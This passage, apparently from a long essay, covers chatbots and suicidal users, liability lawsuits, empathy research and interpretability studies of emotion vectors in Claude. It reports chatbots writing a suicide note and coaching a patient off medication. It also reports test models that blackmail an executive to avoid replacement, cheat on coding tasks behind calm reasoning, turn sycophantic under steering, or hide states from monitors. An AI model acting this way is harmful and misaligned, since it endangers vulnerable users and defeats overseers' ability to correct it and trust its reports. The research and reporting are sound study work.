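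Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of reviewers would cost a company $40 million a year and prevent 20 deaths, and that a court would award $10 million for each death. If the company had to pay for every death, it would expect to pay $200 million without the reviewers, so it would hire them. But if only one family in ten sued and won, it would expect to pay $20 million and would save money by not hiring them. Many families never sue because they never find out about the chats. Rottenberg's mother learned of them only because a friend asked to see the laptop.

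Strong enough pressure on a company can change how it trains its models to respond to users. A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, offers weak evidence of this. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her come off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. This may be because copyright owners, unlike patients, had been suing AI companies for years.

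Another approach is monitoring, in which a separate program scores messages for danger. According to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are true, the company's software detected the danger and its chatbot repeated the standard advice, but nobody was responsible for doing more.

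Human reviewers are meant to be that person. Since September 2025 parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If the system detects signs of acute distress, a small team reviews the case and can alert the parents. Trusted Contact works similarly for adults who have named someone in advance. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. California's courts had made much the same distinction in *Tarasoff* and *Bellah*.

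These alerts help only people who have set them up, and they give more strangers access to what users write. In September 2026 two users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, because outside reviewers read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A counsellor's supervisor also learns what clients say, but clients usually know this from the start.

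An alert is also useless unless someone acts on it. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped her prepare for suicide on a school laptop. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* reports that the school's software for detecting signs of self-harm missed the chats but flagged a document she had written about her own funeral. The alert took months to reach anyone, and then it went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. She no longer had any duty to the girl, but she passed the alert on, and the parents intervened in time. The accountable system had failed, and a former employee's concern may have saved the girl.

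### Whether liability makes chatbots worse helpers

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a student there, argued in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* (2026) that this kind of pressure will backfire. They expect companies that fear lawsuits to push a crisis line at the first mention of distress, or to end the conversation. For some people this brings on shame and deepens hopelessness, especially if they already know about the crisis line and came to the chatbot for something else. Users who expect a chatbot to report them will also say less. Miers and Yeh note that fear of the police already keeps some people from calling 988.

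They also think people would lose something valuable. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are self-reports, and nobody can check what the users would have done without it. But if even a few are right, closing such conversations would lead to deaths.

The way liability works strengthens the objection. Suppose, again with invented figures, that conversations with a chatbot save 50 people a year and that 20 others die after conversations that went badly. Ending all such conversations would mean 30 more deaths a year. But the company could owe damages only for the 20 deaths, because nobody can identify the 50 people the conversations save. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore end the conversations.

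Some companies have already moved this way. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the Raine suit, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. Some tests have also found chatbots withdrawing from users who disclose suicidal thoughts.

Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients would avoid treatment or hold back if therapists had to report them. Some later evidence supports him. In a 2014 paper, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found about 5% more homicides where the law made the duty to warn mandatory. This is one study, and it concerns violence against others, but it is a good reason not to require chatbots to report every user who mentions suicide.

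The laws in California and New York don't require this, and they don't require a chatbot to end the conversation either. The chatbot can show the crisis number and then ask the young man what he meant about his family. A company that sends him away is protecting itself, much as clinicians did with their signed promises.

Defenders of liability can also say that negligence law makes a company pay for a death only if the company was careless, and a court could find it careless to abandon someone who has just disclosed a plan. Therapists already work under that standard, and they can keep their licence after a patient dies if they took proper care. This answers much of the objection, but only if courts and juries judge the whole conversation. If they look mainly for a missing crisis number, companies will show the number and do little else.

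Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. They also cite social media as a warning, because platforms under regulatory pressure have hidden or banned discussion of suicide. But those platforms did so even with Section 230's protection, so a similar shield might not stop chatbots from avoiding the subject either. The shield would also remove much of the financial reason to hire reviewers in the example above.

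A narrower liability shield would address their worry better. Lawmakers could protect a company whose system keeps talking to a user in danger, asks him directly about suicide and offers to bring in someone he has chosen, even if he later dies. They could still allow lawsuits against a company if its system flagged the danger hundreds of times and nobody looked. To enforce this, courts would need to see the logs, and families would need to know that the logs exist.

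## Whether feeling makes human helpers more reliable

The former school counsellor in North Carolina may have passed on the alert out of concern, but one case can't show whether people who feel concern help more reliably than people who don't. Psychologists and neurologists have studied the question in students, prisoners, therapists and patients with brain injuries. Few of these researchers observed anyone helping a person at risk, so most of the evidence is indirect.

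### Concern when it is easy to leave

In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues showed 44 women students a videotape of an actress, called Elaine, pretending to receive electric shocks. The students believed the shocks were real. Elaine appeared to find them hard to bear, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. Half the students knew that if they refused, they could leave after the second of ten rounds, while the others would have to watch all ten. To raise or lower the students' concern, the researchers also showed them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests looked either much like their own or very different.

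| What the student believed about Elaine | Took the shocks when free to leave | Took the shocks when she had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine was like her | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Elaine was unlike her | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Batson's explanation is that watching someone suffer causes two kinds of feeling. One is personal distress at the sight, which people can relieve by leaving the room. The other is concern for the person suffering, here Elaine, who is not helped if they leave. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue from this and similar experiments that concern makes the other person's benefit an ultimate goal. Later work fits this explanation. According to *Attachment Insecurity and Altruistic Behavior among Chinese Adolescents*, sympathy tends to go with helping, while personal distress does not when people can get away from the person whose suffering upsets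 them. In the same way, the young man's "I'm fine" could relieve his counsellor's distress but leave her still concerned for him.

But concern weakened in these experiments too. In a 1983 follow-up, when Batson and colleagues made it clear that the shocks would hurt, even students who had mainly felt concern seemed to start thinking about themselves. And in the 1981 experiment, whether students stayed or left depended on a questionnaire about Elaine's interests. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that people who feel concern for someone help because they see something of themselves in that person, so the help isn't purely selfless. The young man needn't mind whether the help is selfless, but concern that depends on likeness has the bias that Bloom warned about.

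In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, people divided real money with a stranger, and a standard exercise in imagining the stranger's perspective did not make them give more. The stranger wasn't in trouble, so the result is better evidence about generosity than about rescue.

### Patients who know what to do

Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had lost part of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, to a tumour and the surgery that removed it. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests and could reason sensibly about social and moral problems, but he felt little and repeatedly made ruinous decisions. Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people normally learn to attach bodily feelings to their options and that these feelings steer them away from bad ones.

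Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this idea with a card game. Two of its four decks pay $100 a card but carry such heavy losses that ten cards leave the player $250 worse off. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 better off. In a 1997 study, ten healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and began avoiding the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. Six patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat before drawing from the bad decks. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

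Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they started choosing well, so the game is not evidence that a bodily signal came before this knowledge. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble unlearning the preference, not because they lacked a feeling.

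A gambler is only looking after himself. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether patients with ventromedial damage would work for somebody else. It compared 25 of these patients with 15 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle at 30 to 70% of their full strength for up to ten credits. The credits were worth real money. They went to the participant on half the trials and to a stranger, whom the participant had met but not seen, on the other half.

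The patients with ventromedial damage earned as much for themselves as the others did. For the stranger they earned about a quarter less than either comparison group. Lockwood and colleagues described the choices with a simple formula,

*V* = *R* − *KE*²,

where *V* is the value of an offer, *R* the reward, *E* the effort, and *K* how much the effort puts someone off. When the patients with ventromedial damage worked for themselves, *K* was almost the same as in patients with other damage. When they worked for the stranger, it was about 2.2 times as high. They also sometimes agreed to work for the stranger and then didn't squeeze hard enough. They reached the required force on 95% of attempts for themselves and on 87% for the stranger, while healthy people managed about 97% for both.

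These patients could see on the screen exactly what the stranger would get, and they were capable of effort. The damage had weakened their disposition to make an effort for someone else. This is some of the best evidence that such a disposition can fail even when knowledge is intact.

The study is weaker evidence about feeling, because Lockwood and colleagues did not measure what anyone felt as they squeezed. The brain region also has several functions. Damage near the midline was associated with less helping, but damage further to the side was associated with more helping than damage elsewhere in the region. Healthy participants, whose feelings were presumably intact, also valued the stranger's money less than their own.

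### Guilt, shame and reoffending

June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez asked in 2014 whether guilt and shame keep people from doing harm again. They interviewed 476 jail inmates soon after they arrived, measured how prone each was to guilt and to shame, and followed 332 of them for a year after release. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it was linked to reoffending in two opposing ways. Some shame-prone inmates blamed others for what they had done, and blaming others was linked to more reoffending. Among inmates who did not blame others, those more prone to shame were less likely to reoffend.

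Guilt also seems to be associated with active help. *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender* describes an experiment in which guilt-prone people spent longer than others on a tedious task for a charity.

This seemingly good case for guilt depends partly on how the questionnaire measures it. Researchers usually describe an everyday mishap and ask how likely the person would be to react in various ways. Many of the reactions counted as guilt are plans to apologise or put things right. Critics argue that such a test measures willingness to make amends as much as any painful feeling. If they are right, the inmates who stayed out of trouble may have done so because they were inclined to repair harm, whether or not they felt bad.

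Guilt and shame are also less distinct than the test suggests. *When style meets strategy* reports that more recent accounts treat them as overlapping experiences whose effects depend on the situation. Even Tangney doesn't think people would be better off without shame. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* notes that she and Stuewig considered some shame in offenders better than nothing, since the only offenders who seemed incapable of shame were psychopaths.

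### What therapists feel about suicidal patients

In 1974 the psychiatrists John Maltsberger and Dan Buie published a paper on therapists' hatred of suicidal patients. They thought the hatred was common and had two parts, malice and aversion. Malice makes a therapist want to hurt the patient, and she is usually horrified to notice it. Aversion makes her want to be rid of him, and Maltsberger and Buie considered it more dangerous because she may act on it without noticing. She might get bored and look at the clock, decide the case is hopeless, or discharge him too soon. They based this on clinical experience and had no figures.

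Therapists now treat such reactions as possible information about the patient, and the psychiatrist Igor Galynker and his colleagues have tried to measure how informative they are. In the group's early study, *Distinctive emotional responses of clinicians to suicide-attempting patients*, Yaseen, Briggs and colleagues (2013) asked clinicians to recall how they had felt when they last saw a patient who then attempted suicide or died. The clinicians already knew what had happened, which could easily have coloured their memories.

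Barzilay, Yaseen and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Responses to Suicidal Patients*, avoided the problem by asking clinicians about their feelings beforehand. The 48 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists in training, saw 346 outpatients between them and rated ten statements, such as "I had to force myself to connect", after the first meeting with each patient. A month later the researchers reassessed 267 of the patients. The worse the clinician had felt, the more suicidal thoughts the patient tended to report, with a correlation of 0.22.

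A correlation of 0.22 is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation, but so are most ways of predicting suicide. Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies in 2017 and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. A more serious problem is that the clinicians' feelings correlated about as strongly with the suicidal thoughts patients already had at the first meeting. Barzilay and colleagues didn't adjust for those thoughts, so a clinician might have learned as much by asking patients about them. Between 16 and 40% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between clinicians rather than between patients.

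It is unclear why the link exists. A clinician's dread may pick up a danger that the patient hasn't mentioned. It may also make her colder towards him, which may leave him worse off. Barzilay and colleagues treat both explanations as plausible. *Clinicians’ Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders* cites a systematic review of ten studies that found the same association but couldn't explain it.

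Even if strong feelings can get in the way, research on burnout suggests that feeling less is not better. Burnout combines exhaustion with a cynical distance from patients, so it is partly a loss of feeling. In 2022 Alexander Hodkinson and colleagues pooled 170 studies covering about 239,000 doctors and found that burnout was associated with roughly double the odds of a patient-safety incident. Maria Panagioti and colleagues found much the same in 2018, but warned that the results depended on how the studies had counted incidents. In many studies doctors reported their own mistakes, and burnt-out doctors may remember or admit to more of them.

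These studies can't separate the effects of numbness from those of exhaustion, and exhausted people make mistakes regardless of what they feel. Making a serious mistake can also cause burnout. Some carers go numb because they felt too much for too long, in which case feeling is part of the cause.

### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopaths seem to offer a cleaner test because they have little concern or guilt but are neither exhausted nor brain-injured. If they fully understand right and wrong and still do terrible things, then something other than understanding normally stops people from doing them.

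*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) is the study people usually cite on this question. The researchers gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In some dilemmas, saving several people meant harming one person at a distance, for example by flipping a switch. In others, it meant attacking that person directly. All three groups were more willing to do harm at a distance, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But in a stress test, the psychopathic offenders, unlike the other men, showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

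With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also asked participants what they would do ("Would you"), which is not quite the same as asking what is right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that answers to the two questions can differ.

Other studies have found gaps in what psychopathic people understand. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in how they judged causing fear. The researchers argue that standard dilemmas miss this difference because people can solve them by abstract reasoning. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which offenders sorted wrongs into moral ones and mere breaches of convention. The offenders' total psychopathy scores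 did not predict how well they did, but those with the flattest emotions did worse. Intelligence explained about half the variation in the answers, and the researchers had made the task easier by telling everyone that half the items belonged in each group. Lacking concern therefore seems to leave most moral knowledge in place, with some gaps where the wrong consists in how the victim feels.

In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that empathy isn't what makes people moral, because autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are feeling but don't behave like psychopaths. Many are unusually conscientious, and some say they work out explicitly what fairness or kindness requires because they can't rely on picking it up. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs to care about doing what there is reason to do, and to see other people's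 interests as giving such reasons. She thought psychopaths lack this concern, and that her account was closer to Kant's view of morality than to Hume's.

Kennett's argument shows that conscientious people needn't be quick at reading others, but not that they can do without feeling, because later research suggests that autistic people don't generally lack it. In 2010 Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues compared groups of boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking, but said they cared less about how their victims felt. Autistic boys had trouble working out what others thought, but cared about victims roughly as much as other boys did. Victoria McGeer similarly replied to Kennett that autistic people's commitment to rules and fairness is itself full of feeling.

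Cognitive empathy doesn't seem to be what makes people conscientious, since psychopaths can have plenty of it. Being conscientious requires giving weight to other people's interests even when ignoring them would be easier. In every group researchers have compared, the people who do this have feelings. Psychopaths have feelings too, since they get bored and angry and enjoy things. Neither group includes anyone like Chalmers's Vulcans, who feel nothing good or bad, so comparing the two can't show whether such a being would help.

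### Is a chatbot like a psychopath?

Several writers, including Montemayor and colleagues, have compared AI systems with psychopaths. A philosopher argues in The Conversation that AI systems resemble what people ordinarily call a psychopath because they can recognise emotions, imitate empathy and use it to manipulate people, without feeling any emotion themselves. She adds that psychopaths set their own purposes, while AI systems get theirs from their designers.

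The comparison between psychopaths and AI systems is right that knowing what is wrong doesn't guarantee acting on it. A psychopath who gives good answers to moral dilemmas may still hurt people, just as a chatbot that explains perfectly why nobody should help write a suicide note may still write one. The offenders who used intelligence and a hint to sort wrongs correctly show how someone can pass such a test without caring about the answer, and a system trained on a vast amount of human writing has far more hints to use.

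The comparison with psychopaths is much less helpful for predicting behavior. A psychopath does harm partly because he wants things, such as money, sex, excitement or revenge, and has little concern or guilt to restrain him. Clinicians' standard checklist for psychopathy includes impulsiveness and living off other people as well as shallow feelings. A chatbot without concern may not have any wants either, so we can't tell from the psychopath's example what it will do.

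Something evidently does compete with a chatbot's rules, because Harry broke one when Rottenberg asked for the third time. Harry gained no money or excitement by writing the note. It more likely did so because it was trained to follow instructions, please the user and stay in character. A company that rewarded longer conversations would add another competing tendency. Nobody has shown that this list is complete, and later models may acquire other tendencies.

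If this account is roughly right, a psychopathic carer and a chatbot should fail in different circumstances. The carer is most dangerous when he stands to gain and thinks nobody will find out, whereas the chatbot would be most dangerous when the user presses hard or presents the request as part of a story, whether or not anyone is watching. A person at risk who wants to be left alone is likely to be the one pressing, so a helper can be dangerous to him even when it has nothing to gain.

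### Which feelings help, and how much

A counsellor's unease is most useful early on, when she is deciding whether something is wrong. It is a weak signal, with a correlation of 0.22, and for some clinicians it depends as much on them as on their patients. It is therefore a reason to ask another question, but not enough to justify avoiding the client or calling the police at once.

Concern matters more once the client has told the counsellor to drop the subject. Elaine's case suggests that concern makes people stay when they could leave, at least while the burden of helping is moderate. Guilt seems to help afterwards, when the counsellor realises what she forgot to ask, and it helps more dependably than shame.

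Researchers haven't worked out the right amount of any of these feelings, but how people handle them appears to matter as much as their strength. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Regulation and Social Affect* combined 58 samples and found that people who regulate their emotions well tend to have slightly more compassion (a correlation of 0.19) and slightly less distress at other people's suffering (−0.12). In a 2014 experiment, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues first trained volunteers to share the feelings of people they saw suffering on film, which made the volunteers feel worse. When the volunteers then trained in compassion, in Bloom's sense, their mood recovered. A counsellor probably does best with steady concern and only as much distress as she can tolerate.

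Some of her work may need little feeling, because a clinic can turn it into a routine, as hospitals have done with safety checks in surgery. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after operations in eight hospitals fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a safety checklist. But in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals after the province had pressed them to adopt such checklists. One common explanation is that some staff ticked the boxes without really making the checks. A counsellor can ask about suicide in the same way, reading the question off a form so that the young man can hear she hopes he'll say no.

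## Whether language models have states that work like concern

A chatbot can also ask about suicide by rote, so the question alone doesn't show what produced it. But researchers can examine a language model's internal workings in ways they can't examine a counsellor's. They can record the numbers in the network while it prepares a reply, change some of them, and see whether the reply changes.

Researchers have looked for functional emotions, which are internal states that shape behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anyone feels them. Nicole Rust, in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, compares this with computer memory. People experience remembering, but a laptop can retrieve a photograph without experiencing anything, and people still call that memory. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would have functional concern if some internal state made it protect people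 the way concern makes a counsellor do so.

### How Anthropic found emotion patterns in Claude

At each layer of a language model, the network turns every word or piece of a word into a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call activations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises a study by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions. They started with 171 words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its own stories and subtracted the average over the others:

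*v*(afraid) = average for "afraid" stories − average for the other stories.

The result is a list of numbers that they call an emotion vector. It gives the direction in which the activations shift when a text is about fear.

Researchers can use a vector in three ways. They can measure how strongly a text activates it. They can steer the model, which means adding some amount *s* of the vector to the activations *h* while the model is working. Or they can remove it, by subtracting whatever part of *h* lies along it:

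steering: *h* + *sv*  removal: *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

where *u* is the vector scaled to a length of one. Suppose there were only two activations, (6, 4), and "afraid" was simply the first of them. Steering by 3 would give (9, 4), and removal would give (0, 4). If changing the vector changes the model's behaviour, the vector is part of what causes that behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked that each vector was most active on passages about its own emotion. To test whether the vectors were responding only to emotional words, they also used messages that were identical except for one number. In one, a user said he had taken a painkiller and asked for advice. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply, and the "calm" vector less active. The full paper reports that fear-related activity was higher for a dangerous dose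 even when the user sounded cheerful. The model was therefore registering the danger and not just the user's tone, which is much of what noticing that someone is at risk requires.

The "loving" vector became more active before and during the model's reply to a user who wrote that everything was terrible. According to the full paper, it rose just before the assistant replied, whatever the user's mood. That could be steady goodwill towards everyone, or just preparation for the assistant's usual warm tone. Either way, a state that rises equally for someone who wants a recipe can't be what makes the model ask the young man a second time.

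The vectors also affected what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it pairs of activities from a list of 64, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings". The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers steered with one of those vectors while the model read an option, it chose that option more often. The state therefore has a small part of what Hume thought knowledge lacked, since it influences a choice as well as describing something. But the model was choosing between items on a list, and nobody was trying to persuade it to choose differently.

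### States that make conduct worse

In a test of misconduct, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critical commentary by two psychologists, report that more "desperate" and less "calm" raised this to 72%, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. (Anthropic adds that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.)

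Steering towards desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. In some of these runs, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so people who monitor a chatbot by reading its conversations could miss a state like this.

More pleasant states can do harm too. Steering with the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, so a warmer model may not be a safer one. When the young man says "Forget it, I'm fine", a model in a more "loving" state might be readier to agree with him. The "loving" vector gets its name from the stories used to produce it, and the name doesn't guarantee that the model will act as a loving person would.

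Unpleasant states sometimes restrained the model. Turning down "nervous" made blackmail more common, as though the model hesitated less. But "happy" and "sad" both made it less common, so whether a state was pleasant didn't determine whether it increased or reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it without leverage.

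The pattern changed again in a later model. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on tasks where it could take destructive actions. Vectors for positive emotions made the model more destructive, and vectors for negative emotions made it stop and think.

Like a counsellor's fear, an emotion-like state in a chatbot is not reassuring by itself. The "desperate" vector also became active when the model read desperate emails from someone else. If a despairing user also activated it, and it stayed active during the model's reply, the model would have something like the panic that a counsellor can catch from a client. The blackmail and programming tests don't show whether this happens with people at risk.

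### Whose state, and a state of what

Emotion vectors also exist in much simpler models than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models it tested, including the smallest version of GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019. Emotion vectors are therefore common and probably come from learning to predict human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that Claude's vectors came from its initial training, while post-training changed how active they were, for example by making "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active.

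Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, suggests that the vectors may not track emotions. People describe dangerous situations in fearful language, so a pattern that represents such a situation will look partly like fear. On this reading, the "desperate" vector rises because the model represents an agent running out of options, and falls when it finds a way out, even a dishonest one. As evidence, Peiris points to an episode in which the model had to prove something unprovable, and vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

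It may not matter for the young man's safety which reading is right, because a representation of "someone is in danger and playing it down" could make a chatbot ask again just as well as a representation of fear. But it matters to developers who want to use the vectors as an alarm. Anthropic suggests monitoring them for signs that a model is about to misbehave, and a company might similarly monitor the "afraid" vector for signs that a user is in danger. If Peiris is right, that alarm would miss dangers that people don't usually describe in frightened language, and it could easily miss a user in danger who flatly says "I'm fine."

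It is also unclear whose emotion the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. The model used these same two sets for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and had no special pattern for its own emotions.

This counts against the assistant having feelings of its own, but it counts less against functional concern. Concern is about how another person is doing, so a model with functional concern would have to represent the user's condition anyway. That representation would also have to change what the model does to help the user.

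*The Pain Axis* (2026) found a "pain direction" in openly available models that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. Larger models almost never chose options that harmed the user, but they did so far more often when steered along the pain direction than along a random one. The study's explanation is that the pain state mainly disrupted the models' avoidance of harm, since they didn't consistently try to escape the state. Like personal distress in human helpers, it didn't make the models more helpful.

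*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) complicates the claim that only harm to the model registers. In 15 of the 64 layers of the largest model it examined, harm aimed at the assistant registered more strongly than the same harm to a co-worker or user. From the middle of each model onwards, harm to the co-worker or user registered more strongly in most layers. So the models do contain information about the other person's pain, and the earlier result may depend partly on which layers researchers examine.

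### What happens over months

Anthropic describes the emotion vectors as mainly "local". They represent the emotion most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, and don't continuously track how the assistant is doing. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the vectors represent the sailor's emotions, and they may go back to reflecting Claude's own situation when the story ends.

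Suppose the young man tells a chatbot on Monday that his family would manage better without him, and on Thursday asks it to improve a cover letter. Fear-related activity in the model could be high on Monday and low on Thursday. A worried counsellor would probably have thought about him in between, but a chatbot computes nothing about him until he writes again. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Chat products make the model seem continuous by resending the earlier conversation with each request or by keeping a separate memory.

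Monday's remark can still influence Thursday's reply if it remains in the text that the product supplies. The model then processes the remark again, and the activity it causes returns.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) shows that such traces can guide later choices. Berg and Kaiser had models describe visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model processed the passages about one zone, they steered it with a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states. Then they turned the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. In the most careful version, the descriptions were identical whatever the steering, so only the stored results of the model's earlier computation differed. Models still tended to prefer a zone after pleasant steering and to reject it after unpleasant steering. The effect was robust in five of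 the seven models.

The preference didn't depend on the model having made the visit. When the passages described visits by a woman named Maya, steering's effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times its original size in the three models tested. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the good or bad state mostly becomes a property of the zone. This falls short of concern, because the model learned that a place was bad, not that Maya needed anything. The experiment also lasted only a dozen turns and relied on states the researchers had put in.

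Over months, the loss of old messages becomes a larger problem. Rottenberg's log was almost certainly longer than ChatGPT could have processed at once. When a conversation gets too long, a product may discard the beginning or replace it with a summary. If the summary of Monday's talk is "has some family difficulties", the model no longer has the remark that should have caused alarm, or anything else that would renew that alarm.

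Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that even a complete log isn't the kind of memory that character requires, because past events must change how the system evaluates things and acts, not merely give it more text to read. Zare also thinks that shame needs a self with a past and a reputation to lose, so a chatbot can write ashamed sentences without anything lasting behind them.

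A hospital ward can care for patients without any one carer being there throughout. A nurse who comes on shift reads that a patient said something alarming on Monday, and she acts on it although she was not there and had not been worrying about it. A chatbot could work like this if its notes kept the alarming remark and reliably changed what it did. The protection would then depend on the notes as much as on any state inside the model, and the developer decides what the notes include.

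### Whether these states amount to emotions

Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion needn't involve a body or a conscious feeling, but they think it has to interpret a situation as mattering in a certain way and then reorganise how the whole system responds. When people become afraid, their attention narrows to the threat, they decide faster, and they become readier to act. These changes last as long as the episode does. Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's vectors partly do the interpreting. They don't think the vectors reorganise the whole system's response, because the model runs every piece of text through the same fixed computation and the vectors only alter the output.

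They also point out that brain imaging has not found one consistent pattern for each human emotion, because the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. A vector for fear that is always the same therefore looks to them more like the concept of fear than like being afraid.

That second argument bears on whether Claude's states resemble human emotions, but a helper doesn't need a human-like state. The first argument matters more for people at risk. A counsellor who is worried about the young man interprets everything else he says differently, so a joke about not needing a pension now sounds like a warning. If a model's state changed only the tone of its next sentence, that state would help him much less.

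However, it is too early to rule out something like this in language models. The layers are fixed, but how much each earlier word influences the next one depends on the activations, so a state could change which parts of a conversation influence the reply most, and researchers could measure this. Many models also write out their reasoning before they reply, and the Mythos Preview results suggest that emotion vectors affect how much reasoning they write. This at least resembles the change in decision speed that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, although Peiris would attribute it to the model representing a riskier situation.

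The philosopher Iwan Williams set out more detailed criteria in October. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the evidence for functional valence, meaning states that function like good or bad feelings whether or not anyone feels them. He thinks models meet some minimal conditions, because they have internal states that are positive or negative, vary in intensity, and arise in suitable situations without anyone asking about them. But beliefs about emotions could meet the same conditions, and so could an actor's sense of what his character is going through.

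Williams therefore looks for four further signs:

| Sign of valence | What it involves | What Williams finds |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The system seeks more of a good state and less of a bad one | Little direct evidence |
| Common scale | The system compares unlike options by how good or bad they are | Some evidence, but valence isn't the only explanation |
| Ownership | The state belongs to the system itself and isn't one it attributes to a character | Unsettled, with some evidence against |
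| Bias | Bad moods make a person notice threats and read unclear situations gloomily | Untested in the studies he reviews |

To test motivation, Williams proposes letting a model press buttons that raise or lower the suspected state, to see whether it treats one of them like a painkiller. Berg and Kaiser ran a similar test on one model, OLMo-2-32B, giving it a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment". It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. In one conversation it used the tool while writing that it had no personal experiences. But the model could read its own gloomy sentences, so it may have been reacting to those and not directly to the state. Williams would rule this out by having the model choose before it writes anything.

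Even if models pass all four of Williams's tests, they might not have functional concern. A model that ends its own bad state is like the students in Batson's experiment who left the room. In another study that Williams reviews, models could end conversations, and they tended to end the kind they rated as making them less happy. If conversations with despairing users are of that kind, functional valence would give a chatbot a reason to leave those users. A system could also have functional concern without passing the tests, because it could dependably act for the user's safety without any state of its own being good or bad for it, as Chalmers's Vulcans would.

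### An experiment that would show functional concern

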